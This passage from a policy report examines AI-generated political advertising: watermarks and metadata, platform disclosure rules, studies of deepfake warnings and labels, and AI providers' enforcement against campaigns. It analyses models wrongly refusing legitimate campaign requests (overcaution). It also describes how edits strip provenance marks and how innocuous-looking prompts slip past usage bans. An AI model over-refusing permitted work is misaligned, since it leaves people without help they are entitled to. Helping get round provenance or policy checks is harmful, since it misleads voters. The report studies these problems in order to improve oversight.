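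A negative result is only weak evidence that a picture wasn't made with AI, because the picture may come from another company's model or from an OpenAI tool whose marks have since been lost.

### What editing does to the evidence

Suppose the consultant who wanted a picture of an opponent at a lavish dinner makes it with ChatGPT. The new file has both the metadata and the watermark. The consultant crops out a waiter and saves the picture in another format, which may well remove the metadata and could weaken the watermark. A second company's tool then animates the picture by generating new frames, and the watermark may not carry over into them. That company may sign its own record. OpenAI's check might show who signed it but would still report no detection. The editor then adds a cloned voice and news footage and compresses the file for television.

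The consultant now has a video, but OpenAI's guide lists no video formats among the files its check accepts. A reporter could upload a still from the ad, or its soundtrack if that runs for 60 seconds or less. A thirty-second ad's soundtrack would fit, but the soundtrack of the Republican Senate committee's 85-second video of James Talarico would be too long to check in one piece. If a still tested positive, the reporter would learn nothing about the rest of the ad.

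An editor can remove metadata without meaning to hide anything, so a provider can't treat missing metadata as proof that a customer broke the rules. It could instead require political customers to keep the original file and produce it on request, which would take an honest campaign almost no effort. Editing software that supports C2PA can also add each change to the record and sign it again, but this works only if everyone who handles the file uses such software.

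### What advertisers must declare to Google and Meta

Both companies require the advertiser to declare AI use, but the advertiser may be a campaign that does not know how its consultant made the file.

Google's disclosure rule, which dates from November 2023, applies to verified election advertisers wherever Google requires verification. It covers synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events." *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) exempts changes that are inconsequential to the ad's claims. Under *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024), the advertiser ticks a box, and Google adds a notice to ads in mobile feeds, in YouTube's short videos on phones, and before or during other videos. In all other formats, the advertiser must add a "clear and conspicuous" notice where users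 are likely to see it.

Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires a declaration for photorealistic images or video, and for realistic audio, if the advertiser used another company's generative AI tools to show:

- a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do;
- a realistic person who does not exist, a realistic event that did not happen, or altered footage of a real event;
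- a realistic event that allegedly occurred, if the material is not a true recording of it.

The last of these fits the Republican committee's video of Chuck Schumer better than most AI companies' policies do, because the video paired a real quotation with invented footage. A provider that wanted to cover "deep-not-so-fakes" could copy Meta's wording.

Meta's rule once covered anything "digitally created or altered" but now covers only generative AI, so a campaign that distorts a real speech with ordinary editing software no longer has to declare it. Meta itself labels ad images made with its own AI tools. Cartoons fall outside both Meta's and Google's rules because they are not realistic. Meta's rule hardly matters in the European Union, because the company accepts no political ads there except voting information from election authorities.

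Meta rejects an ad if it finds that the advertiser should have declared AI use and did not, and repeated failures may bring further penalties. Since June 2026 it has also used software to detect AI in ads. When an advertiser declares AI use, Meta adds that information to the ad and to its public archive, the Ad Library (Meta, 2026). When only the software detects it, the label appears in a panel that viewers reach through a three-dot menu. An advertiser who does not declare AI use may therefore get a less visible label than one who does, unless Meta rejects the ad.

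The Ad Library keeps political ads for seven years and has more than 18 million entries for the United States. Candidates can use it to find attacks that the sponsor showed only to a narrow group of voters. A model provider, which normally never sees what a customer did with a file, could also use it to look up the finished ad. But the library covers only paid advertising. A separate Meta rule applies to politicians' ordinary posts. It requires a label on photorealistic video and realistic audio but does not mention still pictures.

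An archive is also of limited use for finding synthetic media if the entries that contain it are not marked. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from CSMaP at New York University, reports that the researchers' search for AI-generated election content found just 71 examples, and that others who tried had similar results.

### Warnings that viewers believe but do not act on

A clear warning before a video starts is more prominent than almost any disclaimer in a campaign ad. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested how well such a warning works in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The video in the first two shows a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitting that he took a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confesses that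 someone saw her eating meat.

Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or nothing. In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. The table shows how many people in each group thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

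| Experiment | Confession inaudible | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general reminder | Deepfake, specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | 12.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| 2: bribe | 10.4% | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| 3: eating meat | Not tested | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |

The specific warning helped considerably, but about half of those who saw it still relied on the fake confession. Disbelief in the warning did not explain most of these cases. Among participants who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake, 28 of 52 in the first experiment, 21 of 47 in the second and 15 of 30 in the third still used it to judge the person guilty.

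The set-up may have exaggerated this effect. The participants were judging an invented person in an invented story, and the video was almost the only information they had, whereas voters usually know something about a senator before they see a deepfake of him. Some participants may also have treated the video as part of the story, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. The groups were also small, and one had only 34 people.

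*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments, with 1,250 participants in each. In a deepfake video, a synthetic witness accused a fictional local politician of a hit-and-run. Some participants first saw a warning, for at least five seconds, that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was probably false. The warning reduced their belief in the politician's guilt, but they still believed it more than people who had not seen the video. In the second experiment, some participants were also told that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this information removed only about half of the deepfake's effect, compared with an unlabelled video of a respected doctor making the same accusation.

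These cases were also fictional, but they make small samples a less likely explanation for the earlier result. A disclaimer reduces but does not eliminate the harm from an invented confession or accusation, so a provider that bars fabricated statements has good reason to bar labelled ones too.

Incorrect labels can also do harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants saw a real recording of the bribe confession with a warning that it was a deepfake. Of these, 66 percent relied on the recording, compared with 90 percent of those who saw no warning, though the same false warning made little difference in the third experiment. A platform that labels ads using an unreliable detector therefore risks discrediting genuine footage.

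### What a label costs the sponsor

Scott Babwah Brennen's team at New York University tested whether a label harms the candidate who uses it. About a thousand people watched ads for fictional candidates in county commission races. Some ads had Michigan's required label for deceptive AI ads, which says the video was "manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct "that did not occur". Others had Florida's label, which says the video was made wholly or partly with generative AI, and the rest had no label. The ads presented the candidates as Republicans, Democrats or neither.

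Participants found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads had a label. Brennen told Marketplace that the effects were "pretty small", partly because many viewers did not notice the labels. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, as many as 37 percent of participants did not recall seeing any language about AI. The drop in ratings came from people judging candidates of their own party or of no party. People judging the other party's candidates already rated them low. The drop could matter to a campaign even if nobody changes their vote, because campaigns rely on their own side for donations and turnout.

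The result for attack ads surprised the researchers. Without a label, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally. When the ad was labeled, they thought worse of the attacker but no better of the target. Labeling an attack ad thus helps the target only by weakening the opponent who sponsored it.

The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation found a similar drawback to disclaimers in a study it presented in March 2026. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that the foundation made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one without AI and one with a synthetic voice and facial expressions. It showed each version with and without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and viewers recorded their reactions moment by moment. Approval fell sharply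 when the disclaimer appeared, even on the version made without AI. Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, and many viewers missed those in small type.

The consultants in the association have an interest in showing that disclaimers do damage, and the article does not report how many people took part. The word "manipulated" may also have increased the damage, since it sounds like an accusation. But the finding about type size is plausible, and it suggests that a sponsor can avoid most of the damage by making the disclaimer hard to read.

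In a test of commercial advertising, however, labels did not hurt the performance of video ads, and text labels made people remember the ads better, Winslow reports in *Study*. Ad memory scored 36 without a label, 46 with a three-second text label and 49 with text on screen throughout. MediaScience, the research company that ran the test, has developed a platform for making AI video, so it has an interest in finding that labels do no harm. Both results may be right. Someone choosing a shampoo has little reason to care whether the bathroom in an ad is real, but a viewer who learns that a candidate's ad is partly synthetic may wonder what else in it is false.

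Jungherr and colleagues found that people did not like a party any less after reading that it had used AI deceptively. The New York University researchers may have found a penalty because their candidates were invented, so viewers could judge them only by the ad. If so, labels hurt newcomers most and do little harm to well-known politicians.

Even a small loss of support is enough to discourage disclosure if the sponsor expects to lose less by keeping quiet. A sponsor that cares only about winning will label an ad voluntarily if the support it expects to lose from the label is smaller than the chance of exposure multiplied by the support it would lose if exposed. Suppose a label reduces support by half a percentage point and there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will prove the ad is synthetic. The label is then worthwhile only if exposure would reduce support by more than five points.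 These figures are invented, but a campaign is unlikely to lose anything like that much support from having Meta reject one ad.

Campaigns seem reluctant to label their ads. The Wesleyan Media Project found no AI disclaimer on 69 percent of the AI-made ads it had identified by September 2026, though many of those ads did not legally need one. FiftyPlusOne notes that Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles did not label its AI videos. Some sponsors will disclose AI use voluntarily, out of principle or fear of embarrassment. But if a provider leaves the decision to its customers, most labels will come from the scrupulous ones, whose ads probably need them least.

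### Whether a small corner label is enough

A columnist for The Washington Times (2025) found the faint corner label on the Schumer video easy to miss because the ad draws attention to Schumer's face. By early November 2025 the video had more than 1.8 million views on X.

Anthropic's policy sets no minimum size for a label, so it might accept a faint box in a corner. Google is stricter about ads that need their own notice. It requires the notice to be "clear and conspicuous", which a faint box hardly is. Google's is the better standard for a model provider to adopt, because the label is meant to inform viewers, and one that most of them miss does not do that. In the New York University study, up to 37 percent of participants missed the message about AI, and someone scrolling through a phone is probably paying less attention than people taking part in an experiment.

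A provider could make the condition more precise by requiring text in a readable size and strong contrast for as long as the synthetic material is on screen. MediaScience's test supports using text rather than symbols. Although 42 percent of people preferred an icon, it did the least to make viewers aware of AI.

It also matters who designs the label. Google writes the notice itself in its main video formats, so a sponsor can't shrink it or fade it out. OpenAI puts a visible mark on an image only if the user asks for one. It could add one automatically to every realistic picture of a politician. An editor could still crop the mark out, but that would be a deliberate act that the company could punish.

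A label's wording needs as much care as its size. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that describe how content was made from labels that address its potential for harm. "AI Generated" describes only the process, so it would fit a synthetic sunset behind a candidate as well as a fabricated confession. Michigan's wording is more informative about a fabricated confession but would be partly wrong on the Schumer video, because he did say the words. For that video, "Real quotation, invented footage" would be accurate and nearly as short as the label the committee used.

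## What enforcement has shown since 2024

A provider that requires a readable label on synthetic depictions of a senator still has to check whether the finished ad carries one. Providers have published little evidence that they check. They have reported refusing large numbers of image requests and have released a few figures on accounts they punished, but they have disclosed almost nothing about how campaigns used the material they obtained.

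### From a refused prompt to a closed account

Enforcement normally starts with the model, which can decline a request. The model has only the request's wording, any uploaded files and the application developer's instructions to go on. These show that the client is a campaign only if someone has said so, and the model cannot verify the claim. A user who types "this is for Smith for Senate" may be Smith's media consultant or a student with an assignment.

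The next stage is the classifier, a separate program that scans conversations for signs of a violation. It could also scan across an account's history. Forty attack scripts about one opponent in a week would suggest a campaign even if no single script did. This works much less well when a developer's application sends many clients' requests through one account. In 2024 Anthropic responded to that problem partly by auditing how developers were using its models. It also worked with Amazon and Google, which offer Claude through their cloud services and presumably hold those customers' billing details.

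Human investigators can learn far more. They can read the name on the account, look for the customer in campaigns' expense reports, or write and ask. But they have time for few cases, and tracing an account does not always reveal the client. ElevenLabs told Senator Mark Warner that all its accounts are traceable, according to company evaluations published by the Brennan Center (2025). But in the New Hampshire robocall case, a trace might have led only to the magician and not to his client.

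An outside complaint can shorten the search. Microsoft's *Report March 2025* (2025) describes a web portal where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves. A candidate who complains can supply the finished ad and often the sponsor's name, which a model provider usually lacks. The provider still has to establish that its tools made the ad.

If investigators find a violation, the company chooses a penalty. Anthropic gave warnings in 2024 and banned some repeat violators. It could also change its chatbot's instructions, which altered the answers without punishing anyone. OpenAI restricts or terminates access. A suspension applies to the account holder, who may be a freelancer with several clients or a software firm with thousands.

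A client has the most reason to identify itself and explain what the material was for when it appeals. The election statements from OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe an appeal process. A suspended campaign would presumably have to use the ordinary procedure for closed accounts, and an answer that takes two weeks is useless to a party that loses its tools ten days before the vote.

### What the 2024 reports counted

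OpenAI estimated that it refused over 250,000 image requests. Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, reported that Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for images of the same five politicians in the month before the US election. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) gives the number of enforcement actions and the share of use that concerned elections. Google and Microsoft described their measures in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company*, a collection of signatories' self-reports, but gave no counts of refusals or closed accounts there.

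| Company | Refused image requests | Action against users | Share of use or content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 250,000 in a month | More than 20 operations disrupted | Not given |
| Meta | 590,000 in a month | About 20 covert networks removed | AI content was under 1% of fact-checked misinformation |
| Anthropic | None, since Claude produced only text | About 100 actions, including warnings and bans | Elections were under 0.5% of use, rising to just over 1% before the US vote |
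| Google | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Microsoft | Not given | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI's figure of 20 disrupted operations comes from Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI*, which describes all of them as attempts to influence elections. But OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) covers state-linked hackers as well as influence operations, so some of the 20 may have been unrelated to elections.

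Meta refused more than twice as many image requests as OpenAI, but that does not mean its generator is stricter. The totals depend on how many people tried and how often they tried again, since each reworded request can add another refusal. Neither company published how many such images its tool did make, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports.

Outside auditors can calculate a rate because they write the requests themselves. In the 2024 test by Greene, Norton and Shapiro, OpenAI's system blocked 17 percent of the requests and rewrote the rest, nearly always removing the politician's name. Suppose ordinary users' requests were blocked and rewritten at the same rates. If OpenAI counted only outright blocks as rejections, the 250,000 rejections it reported would imply another 1.2 million requests that produced a picture of someone else. If it also counted rewrites, there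 were only about 250,000 requests in all. The two totals differ almost sixfold, and OpenAI's announcement is unclear about which count it used.

Refusing requests that name politicians also misses a lot of political material. Tuquero reports that the fact-checking site PolitiFact easily got Meta's tool to make images that needed no politician's face but could have supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio.

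Anthropic's report comes closest to counting campaign activity, because most of the violations Anthropic found concerned campaigning, which its policy then banned. But the ban applied equally to a candidate's manager and a student writing a practice leaflet, and Anthropic did not report how many of each it had acted against. About a hundred actions worldwide is very few for a year with so many elections. Campaigns may rarely have used Claude, or Anthropic may rarely have caught them. Anthropic also analyzed conversations from the week of the US election, and about two-thirds of the election-related ones were requests for explanations or analysis of politics. But those data don't show which explanation is right, because they seem to come from the consumer app, and a campaign's software vendor would more likely use the developer interface.

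Meta's figure of less than 1 percent is a share of what fact-checkers rated, so it leaves out any synthetic ad they did not examine. Clegg was franker than most about mistaken removals. He wrote that Meta's error rates were too high and that it too often took down harmless content, but he did not say how often.

Microsoft's attendance figures for its training sessions for political stakeholders are inconsistent. By September 2024 it had reported more than 150 sessions and more than 4,700 people. In January 2025 it reported "over three thousand participants", in correspondence released by the Brennan Center (2025), and in March 2025 it reported nearly 200 sessions and over 4,300 people. A running total cannot fall, so Microsoft either changed its definition or made a mistake. The attendance figures matter little, but the refusal counts are also self-reported, and outsiders have no independent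 figures to check them against.

None of these reports separates registered campaigns from other users. OpenAI and Meta each published a single total for requests to depict any of five politicians, and Anthropic published a single approximate total for its enforcement actions. Microsoft reported the most about campaigns, but mainly as possible victims of deepfakes whom it trained and protected. The reports therefore cannot show whether parties were refused more often than the public, or whether one party was refused more often than another. OpenAI could work out part of the answer by matching accounts to the filings of the 39 congressional candidates who have reported paying for its subscriptions, although this would miss campaign consultants.

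### How the Munich signatories reported on themselves

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed how well the Munich accord's 27 signatories had kept their eight commitments. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. Eighty-five percent gave Warner some information, fewer than half posted an update, and twelve companies answered the Brennan Center. Across all three, the companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments.

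These figures measure companies' reporting more than their conduct. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the assessors accepted every company's claims as truthful and rated them by how specific and complete they were. A company that sent no report received a "not met" rating on all its commitments for that round, and missing reports account for 65.5 percent of those ratings. Each company's final score then used its best rating from the three rounds. A company's score could therefore be higher or lower than its safeguards deserved, depending on how thoroughly it reported.

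The assessors could be generous. They credited ElevenLabs with blocking the voices of active political candidates, although its protected list had started with only candidates for president or prime minister in two countries. They were stricter about transparency, where ElevenLabs received a partial rating, partly because it had not addressed publishing what it removed. Anthropic met the transparency commitment by publishing its election tests, so a company could get a full rating without disclosing how many customers it had punished.

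The Brennan Center recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, which a board of outside experts would supervise. To improve on the existing reports, the auditors would also need access to refused requests, a sample of granted ones and the records of closed accounts.

### Dean.Bot

In January 2024, We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting Dean Phillips's challenge to Joe Biden, had a chatbot that imitated Phillips's voice. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers had founded the group, and hedge fund manager Bill Ackman had given it $1 million, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*. The group hired the start-up Delphi to build the bot on OpenAI's technology. Visitors to Dean.Bot could talk with it in real time, and a notice told them it was an AI tool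 and might be wrong.

OpenAI had announced its ban on campaign applications on 15 January. Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) reports that the Washington Post then asked the super PAC about the ban, and that Krisiloff told the paper on Thursday, 18 January that he had since asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. After the Post published an article noting the ban, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late on Friday, and Delphi took the bot offline four days before the New Hampshire primary.

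OpenAI accused the developer, Delphi, of "knowingly violating" its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating someone without consent. Delphi replied that it had mistakenly thought the rules allowed a political action committee to clone the candidate it supported, and apologised to OpenAI and the super PAC. Delphi's explanation is believable because the rule was only a few days old, though a company that sells political clones might be expected to check the rules.

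Spectrum News describes this as the first known case of OpenAI restricting the use of AI in a political campaign. The case shows that OpenAI could act within days, but it is poor evidence that the company could find violations, because the bot was at a public web address that included the candidate's first name and OpenAI acted after a newspaper wrote about it. Krisiloff had once been chief of staff to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspension suggests that this connection did not protect him, but the connection may also have made the story more newsworthy and OpenAI more eager to act.

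Delphi, the vendor, lost its OpenAI account and presumably any other work that depended on it, while the super PAC lost one project. Delphi then barred all political organisations and individuals from its platform, a wider ban than OpenAI's own. Spectrum News also refers to a "new bot" that stayed up until Delphi disabled it. If Delphi had already made the switch Krisiloff asked for, OpenAI's pressure on Delphi removed a bot that no longer used OpenAI's model.

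The disclaimer made no difference because OpenAI's rules against campaigning and impersonation had no exception for labelled bots. The super PAC also could not easily have obtained the candidate's consent, because US law restricts coordination between such groups and candidates. A rule that requires candidates' permission may therefore exclude even outside groups that support them.

### Indonesia's 2024 election

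Indonesia's election on 14 February 2024 was a much larger test of OpenAI's and Midjourney's bans. Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024), based on interviews with 26 people and published six days before the vote, describes hundreds of candidates using generative AI. The leading presidential candidate, Prabowo Subianto, was a former special forces commander whom the army dismissed in the 1990s amid allegations of rights abuses, which he denies. His campaign used Midjourney to present him as a chubby-cheeked cartoon. The cartoon appeared on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers, and featured prominently in TikTok posts with a Prabowo hashtag that had about 19 billion views.

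Midjourney's terms barred users from making images "for political campaigns, or to try to influence the outcome of an election" (quoted in Duffy 2024, *AI in Context*). The cartoon was used for both purposes nationwide. Lusi Yulistia, one of the artists hired to make such images, acknowledged that the application had limits on political content but said she used it only to change a photograph into a certain theme. Her request to the model might well have contained nothing political, but anyone at Midjourney who looked at Indonesian news could have seen the finished billboards. The company did not respond to Reuters.

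OpenAI's technology was less visible but apparently common. Nine senior campaign staff told Reuters it powered many of the tools in use, and the coordinator of Prabowo's digital team said it was part of a platform built for 15,000 volunteers. The campaign of Anies Baswedan, one of Prabowo's rivals, used OpenAI's models in a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about his policies. The campaign of Ganjar Pranowo, the third candidate, used them in a dashboard that predicted talking points.

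A consultant named Yose Rizal built Pemilu.AI, an application that combined demographic data with material from social media and news sites, then used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write speeches, slogans and posts tailored to a constituency. Rizal said he had sold it to 700 legislative candidates, a figure Reuters could not confirm. OpenAI's rules at the time expressly barred campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Rizal argued that his product did not create political campaigns but supported candidates' decisions. That is hard to accept for software that writes their slogans, but he may have described it the same way to a provider.

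OpenAI told Reuters that it was investigating and that an initial review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in the election. Campaign staff openly said the tools had been used. Both could have been sincere, because Microsoft hosted Pemilu.AI on its Azure cloud, and if the application also reached GPT-4 through Azure, OpenAI may have had no account of its own to find. Rizal said he had worked closely with Microsoft to follow the rules, and Microsoft would not discuss a customer. He was also trying out Google's AI after its sales team approached him. Google told Reuters that it did not restrict campaign use of its chatbot beyond a ban on misinformation.

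Prabowo's camp made the only withdrawal Reuters mentions, and no provider was involved. It took down a chatbot soon after its December launch, when the chatbot described Indonesia's state ideology as having seven pillars instead of five. Providers may have acted later or in private, but less than a week before the election, their bans had not visibly stopped any of the campaigns.

Golkar, a party that backed Prabowo, went further and released videos in which Suharto, the country's late strongman ruler, urged people to vote for its candidates. A party official said his image was made with Midjourney and Leonardo AI, and his voice with ElevenLabs' software and in-house technology. The videos carried an AI label, and most Indonesians probably knew Suharto was dead, so few can have mistaken them for real recordings. But he could not consent to the endorsement. ElevenLabs and Leonardo AI did not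 answer Reuters' questions.

Duffy asks whether it is better for a company to publish a policy it cannot enforce fairly or to have no policy. She regards Midjourney's wording as a statement of values rather than an enforceable rule, and doubts that any digital platform has ever enforced its rules equally around the world. OpenAI's actions support that doubt. In the same few weeks, it shut out the maker of Dean.Bot, an American chatbot, and found no evidence of a set of Indonesian ones. An unenforced ban also puts the campaigns that obey it at a disadvantage, because they give up tools that their rivals keep using.

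Still, the harm in Indonesia seems to have been limited. Nobody mistook the cartoon for a photograph, and three election watchers told Reuters that they had not seen AI spread false information at scale. Supporters argued that the tools gave legislative candidates help that only rich campaigns could otherwise buy. The case is strong evidence that companies did not enforce campaign bans, but we can infer little from it about how well they would have enforced a narrower rule against deception.

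### What OpenAI has disclosed in 2026

OpenAI last updated its statement on the midterms on 20 October 2026, by which time researchers had found more than 200 AI-made political ads. In the statement, OpenAI says its detection and enforcement have improved since 2024, but it doesn't say how many requests it refused or accounts it closed, or name any campaign, super PAC or vendor it acted against. The claim of improvement therefore has no public evidence behind it. OpenAI may have acted privately, and many of the ads may have come from other companies' tools, so the lack of names doesn't prove that it took no action.

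OpenAI has regularly published its findings on covert influence operations since February 2024, so it has experience reporting misuse. Reporting on campaigns is more delicate, because announcing in October that a party's consultant had lost his account would become a campaign issue, and the other side would use it in an ad. Publishing totals after the vote would avoid most of that problem, particularly if they showed how many warnings and suspensions went to registered campaigns and how many were reversed.

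### Anthropic's 600 prompts

In April 2026 Anthropic published results from testing its models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. The appropriate response was to decline the harmful requests and comply with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8 percent, which implies one mistake in 600.

Including legitimate requests is a strength of the test, because a model that refused everything political would score only 50 percent. If the test only counted refusals, that model would look excellent. The test also shows how much Anthropic's rules have changed. Most of the violations Anthropic found in 2024 concerned campaigning, but in 2026 a model loses marks for refusing legitimate campaign requests. A fall in Anthropic's enforcement numbers between those years would therefore not prove that campaigns had changed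 their behavior.

But the score measures how models respond to prompts for which Anthropic had already decided the correct answer. The harm also has to be recognisable in the request for the test to capture it. In practice, a consultant may ask for a thirty-second monologue in the voice of a tired senator, which could be satire, fiction or the script for a deepfake. The test doesn't check whether the script is later fed into another company's video generator or whether the finished ad has a label. A model could therefore score 100 percent and still have helped write deceptive ads, if the requests looked innocent.

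The test's mix of prompts is also artificial. Half were harmful, but in Anthropic's own sample of ordinary use before the midterms, perhaps one election conversation in 250 broke the rules. If Sonnet's one mistake was refusing a legitimate request, its error rate on such requests was one in 300. At that rate, in ordinary use it would wrongly refuse almost as many honest users as it correctly refused rule-breakers. One mistake is far too little evidence to establish the rate, but the calculation shows why a nearly perfect score on a balanced test can still mean a noticeable burden on honest campaigns.

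Anthropic ran a harder test of influence operations, in which simulated users worked towards a deceptive goal over several turns. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent. These lower scores probably better indicate how models respond to people who reveal their purpose gradually, as a consultant building an ad might. But the simulations involved fake personas and coordinated manipulation, which a campaign that signs its ads may not use. Anthropic has also released newer models and rewritten its election rules since April, so neither result shows how well its current models follow its current policy.

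Testing detection would need a different exercise. Outside testers could pose as a consultant, open an ordinary account and, over several weeks, make the parts of a deceptive ad for a fictional candidate, mixed in with plenty of honest work. Some requests would go through another developer's application. The testers would never broadcast the ad, but they could send it to the provider with a complaint from the fictional opponent. They would then record whether the provider had noticed anything before the complaint, how long it took to connect the ad to the account, and whether it also punished a second account that had made only honest ads.

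## Whether verified campaigns should get different treatment

Providers could report how they treat campaigns if they identified them by asking customers for proof. They would then have to decide whether verified campaigns may do more with the tools than other customers, the same, or less. None of the policies described so far gives registered campaigns extra permission to make synthetic media, and OpenAI's campaign rule expressly covers all users.

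### More latitude, the same rules or stricter ones

The case for more latitude starts from accountability. A registered campaign has an address, a treasurer and a candidate on the ballot, so a court can fine it, an opponent can sue it and voters can reject it. Its speech is also the kind the law protects most carefully, and it works to a deadline. A mistaken refusal on the Sunday before a vote means the campaign loses the ad, whereas a hobbyist could try again the next week. Delphi, the start-up behind Dean.Bot, took a similar view when it assumed that OpenAI's rules let a political action committee clone the candidate it supported. OpenAI itself treats registration as a reason for trust outside campaigning. It has offered voting-system manufacturers registered with the US Election Assistance Commission free special access to its models for cyber defence.

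But accountability hasn't restrained campaigns enough to support this argument. The Republican Senate committee put its name on its deepfakes of Chuck Schumer and James Talarico. Courts can't fine sponsors for misleading ads that are legal, and voters may not punish them either. Knowing who made a fabricated scene makes a breach easier to punish, but the scene is just as misleading, so knowing its source can't justify a looser standard of honesty.

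The main argument for giving everyone the same rules is that a fake misleads viewers in the same way whoever made it. A viewer who takes the synthetic beauty salon for real footage of Jon Ossoff is equally wrong whether a student or a super PAC made it. Public Citizen's model law reflects this reasoning by judging a fake on how it appears to a reasonable person. Under uniform rules, a company also doesn't have to define what counts as a campaign. OpenAI and Anthropic both write their election rules this way, and Anthropic's basic prohibitions apply to "all users and use cases".

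However, some uniform rules depend on who the customer is. A company that allows voice clones only with the speaker's consent has to distinguish a candidate from a stranger who uploads the same recording.

Advocates of stricter rules can point to campaigns' reach, authority and motive. A campaign can pay to show people the same deepfake repeatedly, which may increase the damage. Voters would probably trust a text about a changed polling place more if it came from a party than from a stranger. A campaign also gains directly when its rival loses. Under Minnesota's deepfake law, state and local candidates already face the extra penalty of losing their nomination or office.

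These points support extra duties better than extra bans. Keeping the source files for an ad costs a party almost nothing, but if a provider refused to make satire for parties while making it for everyone else, that work would move to allied super PACs. Registration is also a poor measure of reach. A candidate for county commissioner may have a few hundred followers, while a single repost by Elon Musk can give a parody a huge audience. Duties that grow with spending or audience would fit these points better.

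The sensible policy is to apply the same deception test to every customer and offer campaigns optional verification. A campaign that proves its identity would get access to functions that depend on identity or consent, and would accept extra duties in return.

### What existing schemes check

Google and Meta already verify political advertisers. Meta, then called Facebook, began requiring US political advertisers to prove their identity and location in 2018. It now also asks them for a tax number or a Federal Election Commission number. Google accepts similar proof. Its *Update to Political content policy (January 2022)* (2022) allows an organisation relying on its tax number to send a recent bank statement or business credit report showing its name and that number. Such documents show that an organisation exists but reveal little about who controls it.

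According to Google's *Election advertising verification*, Google withdraws verification from advertisers who break its election rules or lied in their application, and requires the rest to renew it periodically. But verifying an advertiser's identity doesn't guarantee that its ads are labeled honestly. Harbath and Schiff (2019), who then worked at Facebook, reported that some advertisers had tried to use misleading "Paid for by" disclaimers despite the company's requirements. Viewers may also miss the payer's name, which on YouTube is behind an icon, as Google's *Apply for Election Ads verification* explains.

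AI companies' programmes for security professionals are a closer model, because they change what the AI will do for an approved customer. Criminals and legitimate testers use the same techniques to break into computer systems, so OpenAI and Anthropic restrict some of this work for ordinary accounts and relax the limits for customers they have vetted.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can join only the lowest, and must show a government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic retains participants' data to look for misuse, with some exceptions. It aims to decide applications for the lowest tier in two days and for the middle tier in two weeks, but says middle-tier decisions now take longer. All three tiers prohibit election interference.

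OpenAI's equivalent is now called Daybreak access. *Request Daybreak Access* asks applicants for extra identification and a professional purpose, but says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page under the programme's earlier name, adds that approval is not automatic. The Albanian version of the application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, includes the contract terms in English. A customer guarantees that its answers are true and agrees to let only its own staff use the access and to cover certain costs if a breach leads to claims against OpenAI.

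A campaign scheme should also follow security work in requiring consent. A tester may attack a bank's systems because the bank has agreed to it, and a candidate can likewise agree to let a provider clone her voice. Her party can't give that permission for her opponent, however thoroughly the provider has verified the party.

### A possible scheme

The table adapts these precedents to campaigns.

| Condition | Existing model | Version for campaigns |
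|---|---|---|
| Proof of registration | FEC or state registration number, for Google's advertisers | The provider finds the campaign in the official register and sends a code to the contact listed there |
| Named responsible person | Company officer who signs off work for clients, at Anthropic | A campaign officer with checked ID answers for each finished file |
| Consent for likenesses | Advance authorisation from whoever controls the system, at Anthropic | The person shown gives live consent for a stated use and period |
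| Disclaimer | Notice that Google adds to its main video ad formats | The provider's software puts a readable notice in realistic video |
| Retained records | Data retention, at Anthropic | The provider keeps requests and source files, and the campaign sends it the final ad |
| Suspension | Return to ordinary access, at OpenAI | The campaign first loses the extra functions, and its whole account only after a serious or repeated breach |

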